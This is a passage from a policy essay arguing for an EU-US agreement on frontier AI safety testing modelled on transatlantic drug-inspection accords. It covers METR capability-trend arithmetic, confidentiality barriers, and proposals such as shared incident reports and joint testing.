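Company secrets held up drug inspections. With AI models, some of the secrets belong to the US government, which never published the June order that made Anthropic withdraw its models. A report on how to get past a model's safeguards is also close to instructions for an attack, so officials have good reason to be careful with it.

Cybersecurity agencies may be better placed to exchange such findings than trade officials. The German Marshall Fund reports that trust between European and American cyber experts stayed strong after the June order, thanks to years of joint operations and intelligence sharing. More than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

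The concentration of leading developers in the United States is harder to overcome. Europe has Airbus to compete with Boeing, but it has no AI developer comparable to the leading American ones. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by experts in a personal capacity, focuses on guaranteed access to foreign models because a European project to match them would cost so much. A government that has to ask for access to models is in a weak position to ask for their test reports too.

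Europe does have some leverage. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, describes dependence in both directions. Europeans use American models and investment, while the American AI hardware industry benefits from research at ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print chips. *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*, an opinion article in EUalive, argues that Europe's leverage lies in enforcing the AI Act, since Europe makes almost no frontier models. But if the EU traded chip machines for test reports, it would repeat the bundling mistake of 1998.

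Competition with China has brought the two sides together on supply chains. After the EU joined the Pax Silica alliance in June, the US government tried to turn it into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the US use of the term "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate. On 15 November, the day the wider pact was due for endorsement, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported a nine-government deal to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China.

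Competition with China mostly hurts EU-US cooperation on safety testing. American officials who see AI as a race have reason to avoid anything that might delay an American model. A transatlantic agreement would also leave out Chinese developers, whose best models can reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 does.

### Ten doublings in three years

The device annex allowed three years for confidence-building, and that was not enough. For AI, three years is a very long time. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

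Three years is 36 months, or ten doublings if the trend holds:

36 ÷ 3.6 = 10, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

In November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 1,024 gives about 27,600 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work. This is not much use as a forecast, because no one could check it by timing people at work. But it does suggest that the models at the end of a three-year trial would have little in common with those at the start.

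The result is sensitive to the doubling time, but that estimate seems fairly stable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reworked METR's method to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the time horizons were much less certain. A 10% error in the doubling time either way would put the three-year increase between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold.

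There is more dispute about whether the benchmark reflects real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam says the gap is growing, which would mean practical ability is doubling more slowly than METR's figure implies.

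Others think ten doublings could be too few. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic to about twice the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the doubling time will shrink.

Most of this disagreement doesn't affect the argument against a long trial. Even if the doubling time were a year, task length would grow eightfold in three years. At METR's rate, it would grow by more than half in 70 days, the time the FDA had to decide on each European country's drug inspectorate.

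Rapid progress in AI most undermines agreements that approve particular tests. A regulator that spends a year checking that a foreign test of hacking ability is sound may find that every new model passes it easily. The FDA avoided a similar problem by assessing the EU inspectorates themselves, including their legal powers, independence and training, which stay much the same when a factory buys new equipment. The EU and the United States could assess each other's AI testing bodies in the same way and let those bodies change their tests as needed.

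### An AI testing agreement modelled on drug inspections

Such an agreement could start with models already on the market and add unreleased ones later. The table's medicines column covers the steps that led to the 2019 success.

| Step | Medicines | Frontier AI | Possible in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to share full reports | US law of 2012, then a confidentiality agreement | Confidentiality arrangement between the AI Office and CAISI | Only on the EU side |
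| Criteria for a competent body | Seven, covering matters such as independence and resources | Similar, plus access to models and secure computers | Yes, if both sides want it |
| Observation | FDA staff observed 12 EU audits | Staff attend each other's tests | Yes, for public models |
| Decision | The FDA assessed 28 countries | Each side assesses one body | CAISI would struggle on independence and resources |
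| Use of reports | Each side relies on the facts and reaches its own verdict | The same | Only if reports record the test conditions fully |
| Deadline | The annex would have ended if the FDA had not finished | A few months, with regular renewal | Yes |

Suppose CAISI tested an American model's hacking ability before release. It would send the AI Office the full report, including the exact model version, the tools the model had and the number of attempts it made. The AI Office could repeat a few of the tests, then decide for itself whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risk.

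The agreement would fail today at the first step because CAISI has no clear power to hand over that report. If Congress gave it clear authority to do so, the next likely point of failure would be the decision on CAISI itself, because its closer ties to the White House would make its independence hard to judge.

Companies could partly fix the first step by consenting in writing to the release of their information, as drug makers could before 2012. A developer might do so to avoid answering the same questions twice. Consent would not release findings that the government itself wanted to keep secret.

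Developers would also want to control what other people saw. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

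That report gave readers its conclusion but left out most of the facts behind it. Drug regulators, by contrast, exchange the facts and reach their own conclusions. A regulator bound to secrecy could reasonably expect to see more than the public does, but the agreement would have to guarantee this in writing.

### Five forms of cooperation

**Shared incident reports** have the best support in the trade record. Warnings about defective medicines were the only part of the 1998 medicines annex that operated. Neither side has to judge whether the other's testers are competent, and a warning is useful even if the regulator who receives it disagrees with the sender about the cause. The two sides would need a common definition of an incident, and each would need a contact who answers quickly. But most reports would come from developers, who may miss an incident or play it down.

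**Joint testing** is the next most promising. FDA officials came to trust European inspectorates partly by watching them work, and AI testers can watch each other work at much lower cost. Two teams can examine the same model in the same week without visiting a factory, then compare results and work out why they differ. Each exercise would be useful in itself, so the two sides would not have to wait for a trial period to end. Giambertoni considers testing and compatible standards one of only two areas that would probably benefit the United States in all four futures in the RAND report, and recommends starting now. For unreleased models, both teams would still need the developer's permission, and possibly the US government's.

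**Accepting each other's evaluators** would be the closest equivalent to the failed annexes of 1998. The AI Office and an American agency would have to agree on who licenses evaluators, who supervises them and who removes a bad one. Similar disputes exhausted OSHA, the FDA and the Commission. The gain would be small for now, since the EU's code already allows American evaluators, and METR's experience suggests that lack of access to evidence limits evaluators more than nationality does. This would become more attractive if Congress created a licensing system for evaluators and gave them a right to see the evidence they need.

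**A common standard written elsewhere** has the strongest link with success in the trade record, but it takes the longest. After adopting its system for chemical test data, the OECD took eight more years to agree on how to monitor the laboratories. A standard hacking test for AI that took that long would be out of date by the time it was adopted. Evaluators could agree much sooner on how to describe a test, including the model version, the safeguards, the tools and the number of failed attempts. The OECD's principles of good laboratory practice do something similar for chemicals. The international network of AI safety institutes is the obvious place to write such a standard, since the United States and the EU both belong to it.

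**Firms could apply the stricter rule everywhere** without any agreement between the EU and the US. Just as chemical companies could reuse their REACH data, an AI company can run one set of evaluations for all its markets. It has less reason to extend a safeguard worldwide if that makes the model slower or less useful for every customer. The company could instead sell a restricted version in Europe or release the model there later. Strict EU rules would therefore probably spread documents and tests more reliably than safeguards. The AI Office would also not learn from this approach what American officials had found.

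### Would the two governments agree?

President Trump opposes international control of AI. According to the German Marshall Fund, he wrote in September that whoever wins AI wins, and that his own leadership and regulatory authority were enough protection against the risks. His administration has a serious argument against a global agreement, since most of the duties would fall on American and Chinese companies, while most of the governments asking for one have no comparable companies. Washington could also reasonably doubt that it could verify China's compliance.

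The EU argues that one country's rules cannot deal with the risks of frontier AI, because harm crosses borders and fierce competition pushes companies to release powerful models without enough testing. A single government can slow such releases only at home. In mid-September von der Leyen went further and called for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

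Some American companies are closer to the EU's position than to their government's. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly asked leaders for an American-led coalition that would set binding safety rules. But chief executives also supported the 1998 MRA, so their backing is weak evidence that an agreement would succeed.

Calcara and Meyers (2026) call a grand strategic agreement "unfeasible now" in *Transatlantic Cooperation on AI and National Security*, which covers export controls rather than safety rules. They blame unpredictable American policy, the lack of a common EU position on China and Washington's habit of giving allies' interests too little weight. The last problem is older than Trump's second term. The Biden administration's rule on AI chip exports put some EU countries, including Poland and Greece, under stricter licensing than others.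 One part of the paper is out of date, since the EU has joined Pax Silica since it appeared in April. But the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June fits their complaint about how Washington treats allies.

Calcara and Meyers recommend regular dialogue to avoid surprises, joint planning for AI security risks, and cooperation on easier subjects such as older types of chip. Giambertoni is more hopeful about a formal partnership, but agrees that the existing channels have not produced one. Giambertoni also considers Europeans' suspicion of depending on the United States a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. American officials who want Europe to keep buying American AI therefore have their own reason to offer Europe some reassurance.

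The German Marshall Fund wants a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, where the two sides could settle disputes over export controls before users lose access. It would build the group on the promised mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. A forum makes sense, because the Dutch government, for one, got no warning in June. The Transatlantic Economic Council showed that a forum cannot make regulators change their rules, but this one could still help in smaller ways, such as giving advance notice. Tying it to the cybersecurity agreement looks like a mistake, because the two sides have only promised to negotiate that agreement, and a delay would hold up the working group too.

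Another proposal, in the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, is a dialogue among legislators from the EU, its member states and US states. They would begin with children's safety and uses of AI that no one should allow, and an outside organisation would run a shared collection of audit reports and test results. The idea came from a visit that state lawmakers from Utah, Virginia and Massachusetts made to Paris and Brussels in December 2025. The dialogue would include people who can change the law, unlike the earlier councils of trade officials. It would suit the exchange of incident reports, because the binding American rules on those come from the states.
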